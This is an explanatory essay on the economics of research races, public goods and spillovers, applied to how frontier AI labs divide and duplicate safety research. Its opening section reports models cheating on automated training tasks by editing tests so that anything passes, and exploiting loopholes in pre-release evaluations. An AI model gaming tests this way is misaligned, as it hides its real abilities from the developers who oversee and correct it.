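# Duplicative Research Races and AI Safety: When Competing Labs Do Too Much of the Same Research and When They Do Too Little

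## Research races and the two ways they can misdirect safety work

A research race is a contest in which several teams work toward the same result and the first to reach it gets most of the reward, as when two drug companies pursue the same molecule. Economists worry that competitors may spend too much on research or too little. Rivals pursuing the same discovery may together spend too much on it, while firms whose results also benefit others may spend too little, because they bear the whole cost and keep only part of the benefit. Both worries apply to the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in particular to their work on keeping those systems safe.

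Suppose that three such companies each staff a team to stop models from cheating on their training tasks, many of which are scored automatically. For example, a model might earn points when the software it was asked to repair passes a set of tests. It can earn them by repairing the software or by editing the tests so that anything passes, and if editing the tests scores well, training reinforces it. This kind of behaviour already occurs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, says that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, the tests that developers run before release. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected in those tests.

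Three teams may be too many if they all plan the same remedy, a second model that reads each solution and flags the tricks. Suppose one team gets it working in March and the others in May and June. If the March team publishes, the other two will have spent most of a year on something they could have copied in a few weeks.

Three teams may also be too few. A method that stops models from cheating helps every company that trains them, every business that relies on software they write, and people who have never bought anything from an AI company but would suffer if a badly trained system did serious damage. When a lab decides how many people to put on the problem, it weighs the cost against its own gain, perhaps a more reliable product and fewer embarrassing failures, and leaves out everyone else's. The total benefit of a fourth team with an unrelated approach could be well above its cost, even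 if none of the three labs would gain enough to justify funding it.

The same three labs can duplicate each other's research and still spend too little overall, because how they divide their effort is a separate matter from how much effort they make. They could have three teams working on one remedy and nobody working on the next problem.

### The terms

Safety research, such as the work of the anti-cheating teams, is technical work that aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect when they do not. Capability research is technical work that aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as a training method that lets a model solve harder problems in mathematics. Gan (2026) distinguishes the two by their effects in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a lab divides its computing power. In the model, capability research advances the frontier,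 while safety research builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

Some projects advance both safety and capabilities. A model that no longer cheats on programming tests, for example, is also a more useful programmer. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this overlap "entanglement" and point out that some safety measures advance capabilities, while others need advanced capabilities to work.

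The remaining terms come from the economics of research. The numbers in the examples are made up.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate (h) | The chance per year that a team finds the result, given that nobody has found it yet | A team with h = 0.5 takes two years on average |
| Capture share (s), also called appropriability | The fraction of a result's total value that the team that found it can keep for itself | A fix is worth $100 million to the world and $10 million to the lab that found it, so s = 0.1 |
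| Spillover | The benefit that a result gives to people who did not pay for it | The other $90 million, which goes to rival labs, their customers and the public |
| Duplication | Effort by one team that reproduces what another team has found or is about to find | A second lab finishes the same fix two months after the first |
| Marginal contribution | The difference that one more team makes to when, or whether, anyone finds the result | A third team shortens the expected wait from twelve months to eight |

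### Research results as public goods

Most things a lab pays for are ordinary goods, such as chips. While one company's training run occupies a chip, nobody else can use it, and its owner can keep others out of the building. But a second lab can adopt the anti-cheating method without taking anything away from the first, so the method is non-rival. It is also largely non-excludable, because keeping others from benefiting is hard. A good with both properties is a public good, and Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as global examples. A good with neither property, such as an oil reserve, is a private good. Academic journals are in between, because any number of people can read the same article but the publisher can charge for access.

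A lab can keep a method secret for some time by leaving it out of its papers. Blomquist and colleagues accept that intellectual property can temporarily restrict a safety technique, but they expect the knowledge to influence practice across the field eventually, partly because open preprints and open-source code have been the norm there. If a method makes a disaster less likely, it also makes everyone safer even while it stays secret, and the lab cannot charge them for that benefit.

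A lab with a capture share of 0.1 expects $10 million from a fix worth $100 million. If the research costs $15 million, the lab will not do it, even though the world would gain $85 million after costs. Each lab also has a reason to wait and hope that another will pay, which economists call free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may under-provide AI safety for these reasons. They argue from theory and from experience with other public goods, such as climate protection and COVID-19 vaccine distribution, and do not measure how far any lab falls short.

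The theory also allows for a lab to fund the research alone if it captures enough of the benefit. If the capture share in the example rises to 0.2, the lab expects $20 million from spending $15 million, so it goes ahead alone and the rest of the world benefits for free. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point about powerful states, which may have enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. If the point also applies to labs, which is an inference, then the degree of underspending depends on the particular result. A lab might have ample reason to stop its coding model from cheating, which annoys paying customers, but very little reason to study a failure that will only appear in another company's model in five years.

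### The average team and the extra team

The anti-cheating method may be a public good, but the reward for finding it first is rival, because only one team can get the credit for a discovery or a few months' lead with customers. The reward is also non-excludable, because no team can stop another from competing for it. Blomquist and colleagues call rival, non-excludable things common goods, and one of their examples is the stock of fish in the ocean.

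Fishing illustrates the problem. Suppose one boat on a fishing ground catches 10 tonnes a day, two boats catch 16 between them, and three catch 18. Running each boat costs the equivalent of 4 tonnes a day. A skipper thinking of becoming the third sees that each boat will average 6 tonnes, which more than covers the cost, and joins. But the third boat raises the total catch by only 2 tonnes. The other 4 tonnes it catches would have gone to the first two boats. After costs, the fleet's daily earnings fall from 8 tonnes to 6. The skipper decided based on the average catch per boat, but the fleet gains only if the extra boat adds more to the total catch than it costs to run.

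A lab that considers becoming the third to work on cheating is in much the same position. If the teams are equally good, the newcomer has one chance in three of being first, and that chance multiplied by the prize is its average reward. Its marginal contribution is something else, namely how much sooner the method arrives. Take three teams that each have a discovery rate of 0.5 and work independently. One team alone would need 24 months on average, two need 12, and all three need 8, so the third team buys four months. (The arithmetic belongs to a formal race model, which the next section sets out.)

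Whether getting the method four months earlier is worth the cost of a third team depends on what the method does in those months. If no model in use can cheat in a way that harms anyone, the earlier arrival is worth little, and the third team is mostly competing for credit. But four months might be worth many times the prize if a lab is about to train a system that could do serious damage. A team's marginal contribution can therefore be smaller or larger than its average reward, and the number of teams in the race isn't enough to tell which.

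The same distinction matters to anyone who funds or praises safety work. A list of a team's published results shows what the team reached first, but not which of those results rivals would have found a few months later anyway.

### Who does safety research, and how much of it there is

Frontier labs, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all do safety research. Estimates of its size are rough and differ partly because they count different things.

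According to the latest headcount, about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The totals cover roughly 120 organisations, with the staff of each estimated from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The 2025 technical figure is more likely to be too low than too high because, at the labs, it includes only full-time safety teams and omits employees who spend part of their week on safety.

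It probably misses many academics as well. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019. In 2026, they made up 8.3%, or 999 papers, at the two of those conferences that had announced their accepted papers. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the category has no sharp boundary, but misclassification is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers with available text had a traceable link to a known safety organisation, frontier lab or funder, so much of the work seems to come from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would not include.

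Outside the labs, money has grown faster than staff. The largest funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 publication *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Smaller groups are expanding too. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to its 2025 announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

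Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a wider tally, listing 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Its entries add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Manifund, itself a small funder, warns that the numbers are often best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another. Totals also depend on definitions. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 donations at $409 million, while the funder itself reported $351 million for a narrower set of programmes. Governments and companies also pool money. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers.

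The labs themselves are the hardest part to measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to track how labs allocate their computing power, and it released a snapshot of its own. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure covers only one week at one company. Anthropic also cautioned, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's total safety effort.

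A small share can still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Six percent of that would be just under $600 million, but the true figure must be lower because part of the $10 billion pays for serving customers and the 6% applies only to research and development. Even so, a single lab's spending on safety computing could be comparable to what a large outside funder gives.

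Staff numbers inside the labs are no clearer. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president in July 2026, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which employees to count as safety staff. The number of companies with some stake in the work is easier to estimate. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

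If money is growing faster than the supply of researchers, the main harm of duplication may be that it ties up people. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. As a funder, it has an interest in encouraging applicants, so it is not a neutral source. But if it is right, a third team on the cheating problem takes researchers who could have started on a problem that no team is working on.

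These totals don't show which problems are crowded. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and only 9 were about control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. The real imbalance may be smaller, because these counts leave out preprints and reports, where much safety work appears. Even so, the two topics probably don't have the same problem. Labs and funders need to know, for each kind of safety result, whether the larger problem is rivals repeating one another's work or too few people trying.

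## Why rivals chasing one prize can spend too much

A boat that joins a crowded fishing ground mostly catches fish that other boats would have caught. Around 1980, several economists showed that a firm joining a research race can likewise gain mostly by winning what a rival would have won. They were thinking of patents, because only one firm can patent an invention and a rival that finishes a week later may get nothing. Their models fit any result that mostly rewards whoever reaches it first. That may include a safety method, although applying the models to AI labs is an inference.

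### The basic model

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled n identical firms competing for the same invention. At the start, each firm chooses an amount x to spend, which buys it a discovery rate h(x). Spending more raises the rate, but beyond some point each extra dollar raises it by less. The first firm to finish wins a prize worth V, and the others win nothing. Firms discount future income at a rate r, so with r = 0.05 a prize that arrives in a year is worth about 5% less than the same prize today.

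Discovery in this model works like radioactive decay. In any short interval of length dt, a firm that is still searching succeeds with probability h·dt, no matter how long it has already searched. Its chance of still searching after t years is therefore e^(−ht). For h = 0.5, that is 61% after one year and 37% after two.

If the firm has rivals whose discovery rates sum to a, and each firm's luck is independent of the others', the chance that nobody has finished by time t is e^(−(a+h)t), and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(a + h) years. Three teams with h = 0.5 each need two-thirds of a year on average, the eight months in the anti-cheating example.

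For a firm to win at time t, nobody can have finished earlier and the firm must succeed at that moment. The probability of this is h·e^(−(a+h)t)·dt. Adding it up over all possible times gives

chance of winning = h / (a + h)

So a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total discovery rate, or one in three for three equal teams. A prize won at time t is worth only V·e^(−rt) today. Weighting each winning time by that value, adding up again and subtracting the cost gives

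expected payoff = hV / (a + h + r) − x

The discount rate enters this formula just as one more rival would, because delay and defeat both eat into the prize.

Suppose the prize is $100 million, which is also the result's total value to society, and r is 0.05. Each team costs $20 million and has a discovery rate of 0.5. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Teams | Expected wait (months) | Each team's expected prize | Each team's expected profit | Rise in the combined prize from the last team | Combined profit |
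|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 90.9 | 70.9 | 90.9 | 70.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 47.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 32.3 | 12.3 | 1.5 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 24.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 19.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

### Business stealing and free entry

The third team joins because its expected prize is $32.3 million and its cost is $20 million. But its entry raises the teams' combined expected prize by only $1.5 million, because it only brings the discovery forward by four months. The other $30.7 million comes from the first two teams, which are now less likely to win. Economists call this transfer business stealing.

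Competition for a single prize distorts how much each team spends as well as how many teams there are. If a firm raises its discovery rate slightly, its own expected prize grows in proportion to a + r, where a is its rivals' combined discovery rate and r is the discount rate. The combined expected prize of all the firms grows in proportion to r alone. With three teams, a is 1 and r is 0.05, so the firm gains 21 times as much as the group. A firm can therefore profit from spending that barely speeds up the discovery. Loury proved that, for any fixed number of rivals, each spends more than the amount that would maximise their combined profit.

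Free entry makes the waste worse. A fourth team still expects a profit of $4.4 million, so it joins, while a fifth would lose money and stays out. The four teams together spend $80 million on a result that one team would have pursued for $20 million. Teams keep joining as long as the average team expects a profit, even though the second team already added less benefit than it cost.

In Loury's model, the number of firms that enter the race depends on whether small labs are efficient. If a lab needs some minimum of staff and equipment to make progress, a limited number of firms enter, and competition among them eliminates the profit. Each lab is also inefficiently small, because a larger one would achieve a higher discovery rate per dollar. If even the smallest lab is efficient, another firm can always enter profitably, and profit approaches zero only as the number of firms grows without limit.

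The example depends on a few assumptions. At a discount rate of 5%, delay reduces the result's value only slightly. At 50%, the second team would add $16.7 million instead of $4.3 million, though that is still less than it costs. Assuming that the teams' luck is independent makes the extra team look more useful. If all three anti-cheating teams rely on a second model to flag the tricks, and such a model can't do so, all three will fail and the third will have saved no time. Parallel attempts that differ from one another are a separate matter. The most important assumption is that the winner's prize equals the result's value to everyone. A lab that captures only a tenth of that value may spend too little even in a race.

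### Paying up front or paying as the race goes on

Loury's firms pay for everything on the first day. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's paper, had them pay a fixed cost F to enter and then x per year until somebody wins. The expected payoff becomes

(hV − x) / (a + h + r) − F

The change reverses one of Loury's conclusions. In Loury's model, once there are at least two firms, each spends less as more rivals join. Money spent at the start raises a firm's discovery rate for as long as the race lasts, and with more rivals the race is likely to end sooner, with another firm winning. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends more per year as rivals join. A firm that wins gets V but gives up the value of staying in the race, so its gain from winning is V minus that value. More rivals make staying in the race less valuable, which increases the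 gain from winning, so each firm spends more to win sooner.

But a higher rate of spending need not mean a higher bill. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that sets out both models, points out that a firm's expected total can fall even as its annual spending rises, because the race is over sooner. An example shows the effect. Let a discovery rate of h cost $50 million times h squared, either once or every year, and keep the prize at $100 million, r at 0.05 and F at zero. Solving each model for the amount that firms would choose gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

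| Teams | Loury: each team's single payment | Lee and Wilde: each team's spending per year | Lee and Wilde: each team's expected total, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 23.3 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 32.4 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 36.9 | 10.6 |

The first rival makes a large difference in both models, since a firm on its own has no reason to hurry except the discount rate. As more rivals join after that, each team's expected spending falls in both models, but their combined spending keeps rising. Lee and Wilde also kept Loury's conclusions that each firm overspends and that too many firms enter.

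Safety teams at AI labs are probably more like Lee and Wilde's firms than Loury's, because a lab pays researchers by the month and can reassign them when a rival publishes. If so, when many labs pursue the same problem, their teams would work frantically for a short time. A lab that had bought equipment useful only for that problem would be more like Loury's firms.

### Competition in research and competition in sales

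Loury took the size of the prize as given, but it depends on what the winner can charge and on who already sells something similar. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, separated competition in the market for existing products from competition in research. They found that competition in the product market lowers innovation compared with monopoly, while competition in research raises it, possibly beyond what is best for society. They also concluded that research in a market can move too fast even while firms take too few risks.

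Their comparison with an ideal planner is less one-sided than Loury's. The planner chooses both the number of laboratories and the effort in each, and according to Vickers the market may have more or fewer laboratories than the planner would choose. *The Economics of Knowledge* (Pollock, 2008), a review of this literature, likewise found that across patent-race models generally there can be too much research or too little. Pollock also describes a 1987 model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which firms choose how many projects to run and how hard to work on each, and the total amount of research doesn't depend on the number of firms. That result relies on fierce price competition between the firms once they have something to sell.

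An established monopolist earns at least as much as two competitors would earn between them, so it has at least as much to lose from a rival's invention as the rival has to gain. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that a monopolist can sometimes profit by investing early to keep the rival out. Jennifer Reinganum countered in 1983 that this depends on knowing when the research will succeed. When the date is uncertain, extra spending by the monopolist also makes its existing product obsolete sooner, so it may spend less than the newcomers and lose to one of them.

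### When a lead makes rivals give up

In all of these models, no firm can be ahead of another. A firm that has searched for five years has the same chance of success next month as one that began this morning, if both spend the same amount that month. Economists call this property memorylessness, and it keeps the mathematics simple. Vickers remarked that such models are not really about races, because past effort counts in a race.

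*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows how a small head start can decide a race. In the paper's simplest example, two firms work at the same fixed speed, and a firm's discovery rate rises with the time it has spent on the problem. The race would be profitable for one firm alone but not for two that both stay until the end. If one firm starts slightly earlier, perhaps by a day, the other drops out immediately, even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of winning would have been almost as good.

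The argument works backward from a later date. Both firms lose money at first, but a firm with enough experience can expect to profit from then on even if its rival never quits. The firm that started earlier reaches that point first and will then stay in the race. The follower would lose money by continuing after that, so it would have to leave. Because it knows this from the beginning, it leaves at once to avoid the losses, and the leader continues alone with no duplication.

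This result depends on the follower having no way to overtake the leader. If it can overtake, it may stay in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues described how this could happen when research has stages, such as a preliminary invention followed by a working design. A follower that gets lucky in the early stage can jump ahead. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower might give up at the start, compete for a limited time or stay for the whole race.

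The other way is to catch up before the leader finds out. Suppose each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late and can advance one or two steps per period, where two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Firms that are level and near the finish both take two steps. A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps, and the leader must choose its own pace without knowing which. A firm two steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. As the information delay shrinks towards zero, so does the lead needed to end the contest. A bigger prize has the opposite effect, because level firms keep up the faster pace for longer. The extra spending is wasted unless faster discovery is worth it.

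Vickers and Christopher Harris studied the same question in models published in 1985, in which two firms take turns to move and luck plays no part. Usually one firm has such a large advantage that it behaves as if the other didn't exist. The firm further from the finish can have this advantage if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. Harris and Vickers's 1987 model adds luck. The follower no longer quits outright, but the leader works harder than the follower, and their combined effort is greatest when the gap between them is small.

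If these models apply to AI labs, secrecy prolongs duplication. A lab that could see in January that a rival had almost solved the cheating problem might move its team to something else. If it learns this only from a paper in March, its team may have spent the months in between duplicating the rival's work. Under these models, crowding would also be hard to observe afterwards, because a problem with one team on it may have had three until two gave up.

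It is not obvious, though, that followers do give up. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, noted that they often speed up instead. After the company Celera Genomics entered the race to sequence the human genome in 1998, for example, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its own target date forward from 2005 to 2003. Doraszelski's model lets both present and past work contribute to discovery:

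h = λu + γz^ψ

Here u is current effort, z is the knowledge a firm has built up, and λ, γ and ψ set how much each contributes. With γ = 0, past work is useless and the model is memoryless again. When past work is useful, a leader can reduce its effort because what it already knows may still produce the discovery. A follower has less knowledge to rely on and eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less hard early in the race if each piece of knowledge makes the next more productive. In this model a lead doesn't end the duplication, and the contest can continue for a long time.

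### Do firms race in practice?

Disk drives are a useful case because the firm with the densest storage could take customers from everyone else. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that manufacturers trailing the leader innovated more. This agrees with Reinganum's reasoning about monopolists and contradicts the models in which followers quit. The pattern held after controls for technological opportunity, financing constraints and the turnover of firms. It was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many entrants, both situations in which one would expect less rivalry.

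A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wondered in *Is AI like disk drives* whether AI firms would behave similarly. One reason to doubt this for safety research is that, while anyone can compare two drives by their storage density, there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, so a lab may not know that it is behind.

The most detailed test comes from the drug industry, the textbook example of a research race. Critics point to cases like the ACE inhibitors, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. One company patented the first in 1977, and others followed until there were at least a dozen, most of them much alike. For *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson obtained confidential records from ten large firms, covering more than 17 years and broken down by research programme. The breakdown matters because a firm's total budget doesn't show which rivals it is competing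 with. Five of the firms were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, according to Cockburn's chapter in *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1999), published by Britain's Office of Health Economics.

Cockburn compared the idea that firms race to a gold rush, in which news of a find sends everyone to the same place and each nugget one firm digs up leaves fewer for the rest. To test this, the researchers checked whether a firm spent more on a programme when its rivals did. They controlled for demand and for scientific breakthroughs, which they identified partly from the 100 most-cited life-science papers of each year. A firm's spending had almost no connection with its rivals' spending. By far the best predictor was what the firm had spent on the programme the year before.

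This counts against the idea that drug firms match one another's budgets, but it is weaker evidence about waste. Three firms with steady budgets can duplicate each other's work for a decade without reacting to one another, and in Loury's model the loss comes from the level of spending. Cockburn also conceded that followers giving up would produce a weak correlation too. Firms can also pay attention to rivals without matching their budgets. Cambridge Judge Business School reported in 2023 on a study of more than 9,000 drug projects at the 15 largest firms, which found that companies watch each other's early investments closely and can read too much into them.

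Cockburn and Henderson tested more directly for duplication by looking at whether rivals were using up a limited stock of discoveries. They measured productivity as important patents per research dollar, counting a patent as important if the firm had filed it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. If rivals were using up the stock, a firm's productivity should fall when theirs rises, but it rose instead. According to OHE's volume, a firm whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive.

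The study covers only ten firms, measures output in patents rather than medicines, and leaves out drug testing, which is much more expensive than discovery. Cockburn and Henderson also said they could not tell whether the industry does too much research or too little, since they had no measure of its value to society. A dozen similar drugs may be worth having if patients respond to them differently. Still, the result fits poorly with the standard race model, in which a rival's success only ends the race. In the drug data, rivals' successes seem to have made a firm's own research more productive, so a second team on the same problem may be worth more than the four or five million dollars the model implies.

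## Why firms spend too little when results leak to others

The race models assume that the winner keeps the whole value of the result. If the winner would keep only a small share, there may be no race at all, even when the value of the research to the world would be well above its cost.

Two economists who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described this problem well before anyone modeled patent races. Richard Nelson did so in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argued more generally about why markets handle information badly.

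### The firm's stopping point

Nelson reasoned that a firm keeps adding research until the next dollar would bring it less than a dollar. Suppose a firm can fund any of four projects that cost $10 million each and are worth $80 million, $40 million, $16 million and $8 million to the world. The first three are worth more than they cost. But if the firm captures only half of the value, it expects $40 million, $20 million, $8 million and $4 million, so it funds only the first two.

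The shortfall is largest for basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product. Nobody can predict where its results will be useful. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture, and they fell ill and recovered. He later injected the same chickens with a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy, so he changed direction to find out why. A poultry company that had paid for the experiment could have profited from healthier chickens, but not from what doctors learned about immunity.

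A firm with many lines of business has a better chance of using an unexpected result. DuPont's research on long-chain molecules led to nylon, which was used in textiles, cars and military equipment, and DuPont already operated in all three industries. Nelson therefore expected the firms that support basic research to have many lines of business, though they need not be monopolies. Even these firms would hesitate to fund research if the payoff was risky or many years away.

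Nelson also inferred, from the fact that some companies pay for basic research, that society would benefit from more of it. If they do it for profit, the last dollar they spend must earn them roughly a dollar back, and outsiders gain as well. This assumes that a university or public laboratory could do similar work at no greater cost. Nelson did not consider the argument conclusive, because basic research isn't a uniform product that one can buy from either supplier.

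Arrow gave a related reason for the shortfall, which is that a firm can't easily charge everyone who benefits from its research. If elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, the beneficiaries include every manufacturer that uses the metal for this reason, any inventor who goes on to test chemically similar metals, and anyone who profits from what that inventor finds. A patent system that collected a fair payment from all of them would be impossibly complicated. Charging for information is hardest when people use it for further research, which is almost the only use of the results of basic research. A firm could profit from such results by withholding them, but then everyone else's research would be less efficient.

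Risk also leads firms to spend too little on research. A research team can't buy insurance against failure, because a team that gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A large company can run many small projects and use the successes to cover the losses from the failures, but Arrow considered this an imperfect substitute for insurance.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of the early argument but corrected two parts of it. He had assumed that nobody could patent a scientific finding, but American courts have since allowed patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. He feared that such patents would slow progress by letting their owners decide who could build on a result. He had also pictured basic researchers as largely unaware of practical uses, until his own study of the transistor changed his mind.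 William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and explaining it led Shockley to new physics.

Most modern research takes place in fields that seek both deep understanding and practical solutions, and Nelson included computer science among them. Much safety research is probably of this kind. A study of why a model cheats might improve a lab's product next year and also help people working on quite different failures, but the lab can charge only for the first benefit.

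### Why a finder can't simply sell the result

A lab that could sell its safety methods to everyone who benefits would have no reason to spend too little on research. Arrow pointed out that selling information is hard even when buyers are easy to find, because they don't know what it is worth until they see it, and by then they don't need to pay for it.

Suppose one lab offers to sell another a method for stopping models from cheating, such as having a separate model read each solution in a particular way. If the seller describes the method before the sale, it may give away most of what it had to sell. If it refuses, the buyer must guess what the method is worth. Arrow suggested that such a buyer might go by the average value of similar information in the past, so it would pay too much for poor methods and too little for good ones.

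An enforceable patent would let the seller describe the method safely, but using the method tends to reveal part of it, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them. The first buyer can also pass the method on at almost no cost.

A firm that manages to charge for a research result keeps away some people who could have used it. Research results are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so once a result exists, the best price for society is zero. But at that price, nobody earns anything by producing it.

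### What a perfect patent would leave uncaptured

Arrow also showed that an inventor may capture less than the full value of an invention even when nobody can copy it. To see why, suppose buyers buy 100 − p units of a product when the price is p dollars. Competing manufacturers make it for $60 a unit and sell it at that price, so they sell 40 units.

An inventor finds a way to make a product for $50 a unit and holds an unbreakable patent on the method. The most profitable royalty is $10 a unit, which brings in $400 and leaves the price at $60. If manufacturers could use the method for free, the price would fall to $50 and the total benefit would be $450, because ten more units would be sold. The inventor's capture share is $400 divided by $450, or 0.89.

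Now suppose the invention cuts the cost to $10. The most profitable royalty is $45, which brings in $2,025 and lowers the price to $55. Free use would have been worth $3,250, so the capture share is only 0.62. Arrow tentatively inferred from cases like these that there is a bias against major inventions.

A monopolist has even less reason to invent. With the same customers and a cost of $60 per unit, it would sell 20 units at $80 and earn $400. Cutting the cost to $50 would raise its profit to $625, a gain of $225. The inventor who licenses to competing manufacturers would gain $400. The monopolist gains less because it was already making money from the old method and applies the saving to fewer units.

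Arrow concluded that a market economy would underinvest in research and that an agency that doesn't depend on profit would have to pay for part of it. His argument doesn't show how large the shortfall is, which later economists tried to estimate by comparing the social and private returns to research.

### Leakage also makes research cheaper

Leakage reduces a firm's reward, but it also saves other firms from having to find the same thing. Michael Spence put both effects into one model in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984). A firm's useful knowledge z depends on its own research m and on a fraction β of every other firm's research:

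z = m + β × (the other firms' research)

If β is 0, nothing leaks, and if β is 1, everything does. When n firms each do the same amount of research, each needs only z / (1 + β(n − 1)) of its own to reach a level z, so the industry's total bill is

total cost = nz / (1 + β(n − 1))

Suppose three firms each need knowledge that would cost $30 million to produce alone. Without leakage, they spend $90 million in total. If half of each firm's research leaks to the others (β = 0.5), they spend $45 million. If all of it leaks (β = 1), they spend $30 million and duplicate nothing.

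Each firm has less reason to pay for its share of research because the results also help its competitors. Spence found that if a subsidy restores the incentive, an industry with high leakage can do better than one with little, since it gets the same knowledge for less money. Blocking leakage is therefore not necessarily the best response.

### Two rivals that learn from each other

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how much research two such firms would choose. The firms make the same product. Each first decides how much to lower its production cost through research, and then how many units to sell. If firm 1 does research x₁ and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's cost per unit is

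A − x₁ − βx₂

where A is the cost before any research. Research has diminishing returns, so lowering the unit cost by x costs kx²/2, and k sets how expensive research is. The market price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. After the research is done, firm 1 will sell

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The main result is in the last term, which combines two effects of firm 2's research on firm 1. The research leaks and lowers firm 1's cost, which contributes the 2β. It also lowers firm 2's own cost, so firm 2 takes some of firm 1's sales, which contributes the −1. The two effects cancel at β = 1/2, so one firm's research helps the other on balance when β is higher and harms it when β is lower.

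Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect on each other. If they agree on research jointly but still compete for customers, they take it into account. Each firm's research in the two cases is

separate: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bk − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

joint: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bk − (1 + β)²]

When β is above 1/2, each firm's research benefits the other, and each does too little of it on its own, so an agreement leads them to do more. When β is below 1/2, research is partly business stealing, a way to take the other firm's customers, so an agreement leads them to do less.

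With a − A = $100, b = 1 and k = 4, the formulas give the following amounts. The research columns show how many dollars each firm's own research takes off its unit cost.

| Leakage (β) | Research by each firm, deciding separately | Research by each firm, deciding jointly | Research by each firm under an ideal planner | Full fall in unit cost when firms decide separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
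| 0.25 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 19.4 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.75 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 35.4 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 50.0 | 12.5 |

Separate firms do half as much research under complete leakage as under no leakage. Their costs fall by the same amount in both cases, and by slightly more when leakage is partial, because each firm also benefits from what the other finds. Research spending can therefore fall without a fall in useful knowledge. The larger loss is the gap between what the firms do and what the planner would do, which grows quickly as leakage rises. Part of that gap is unrelated to leakage and arises because the planner also sells the product at cost, and so applies each saving to more units.

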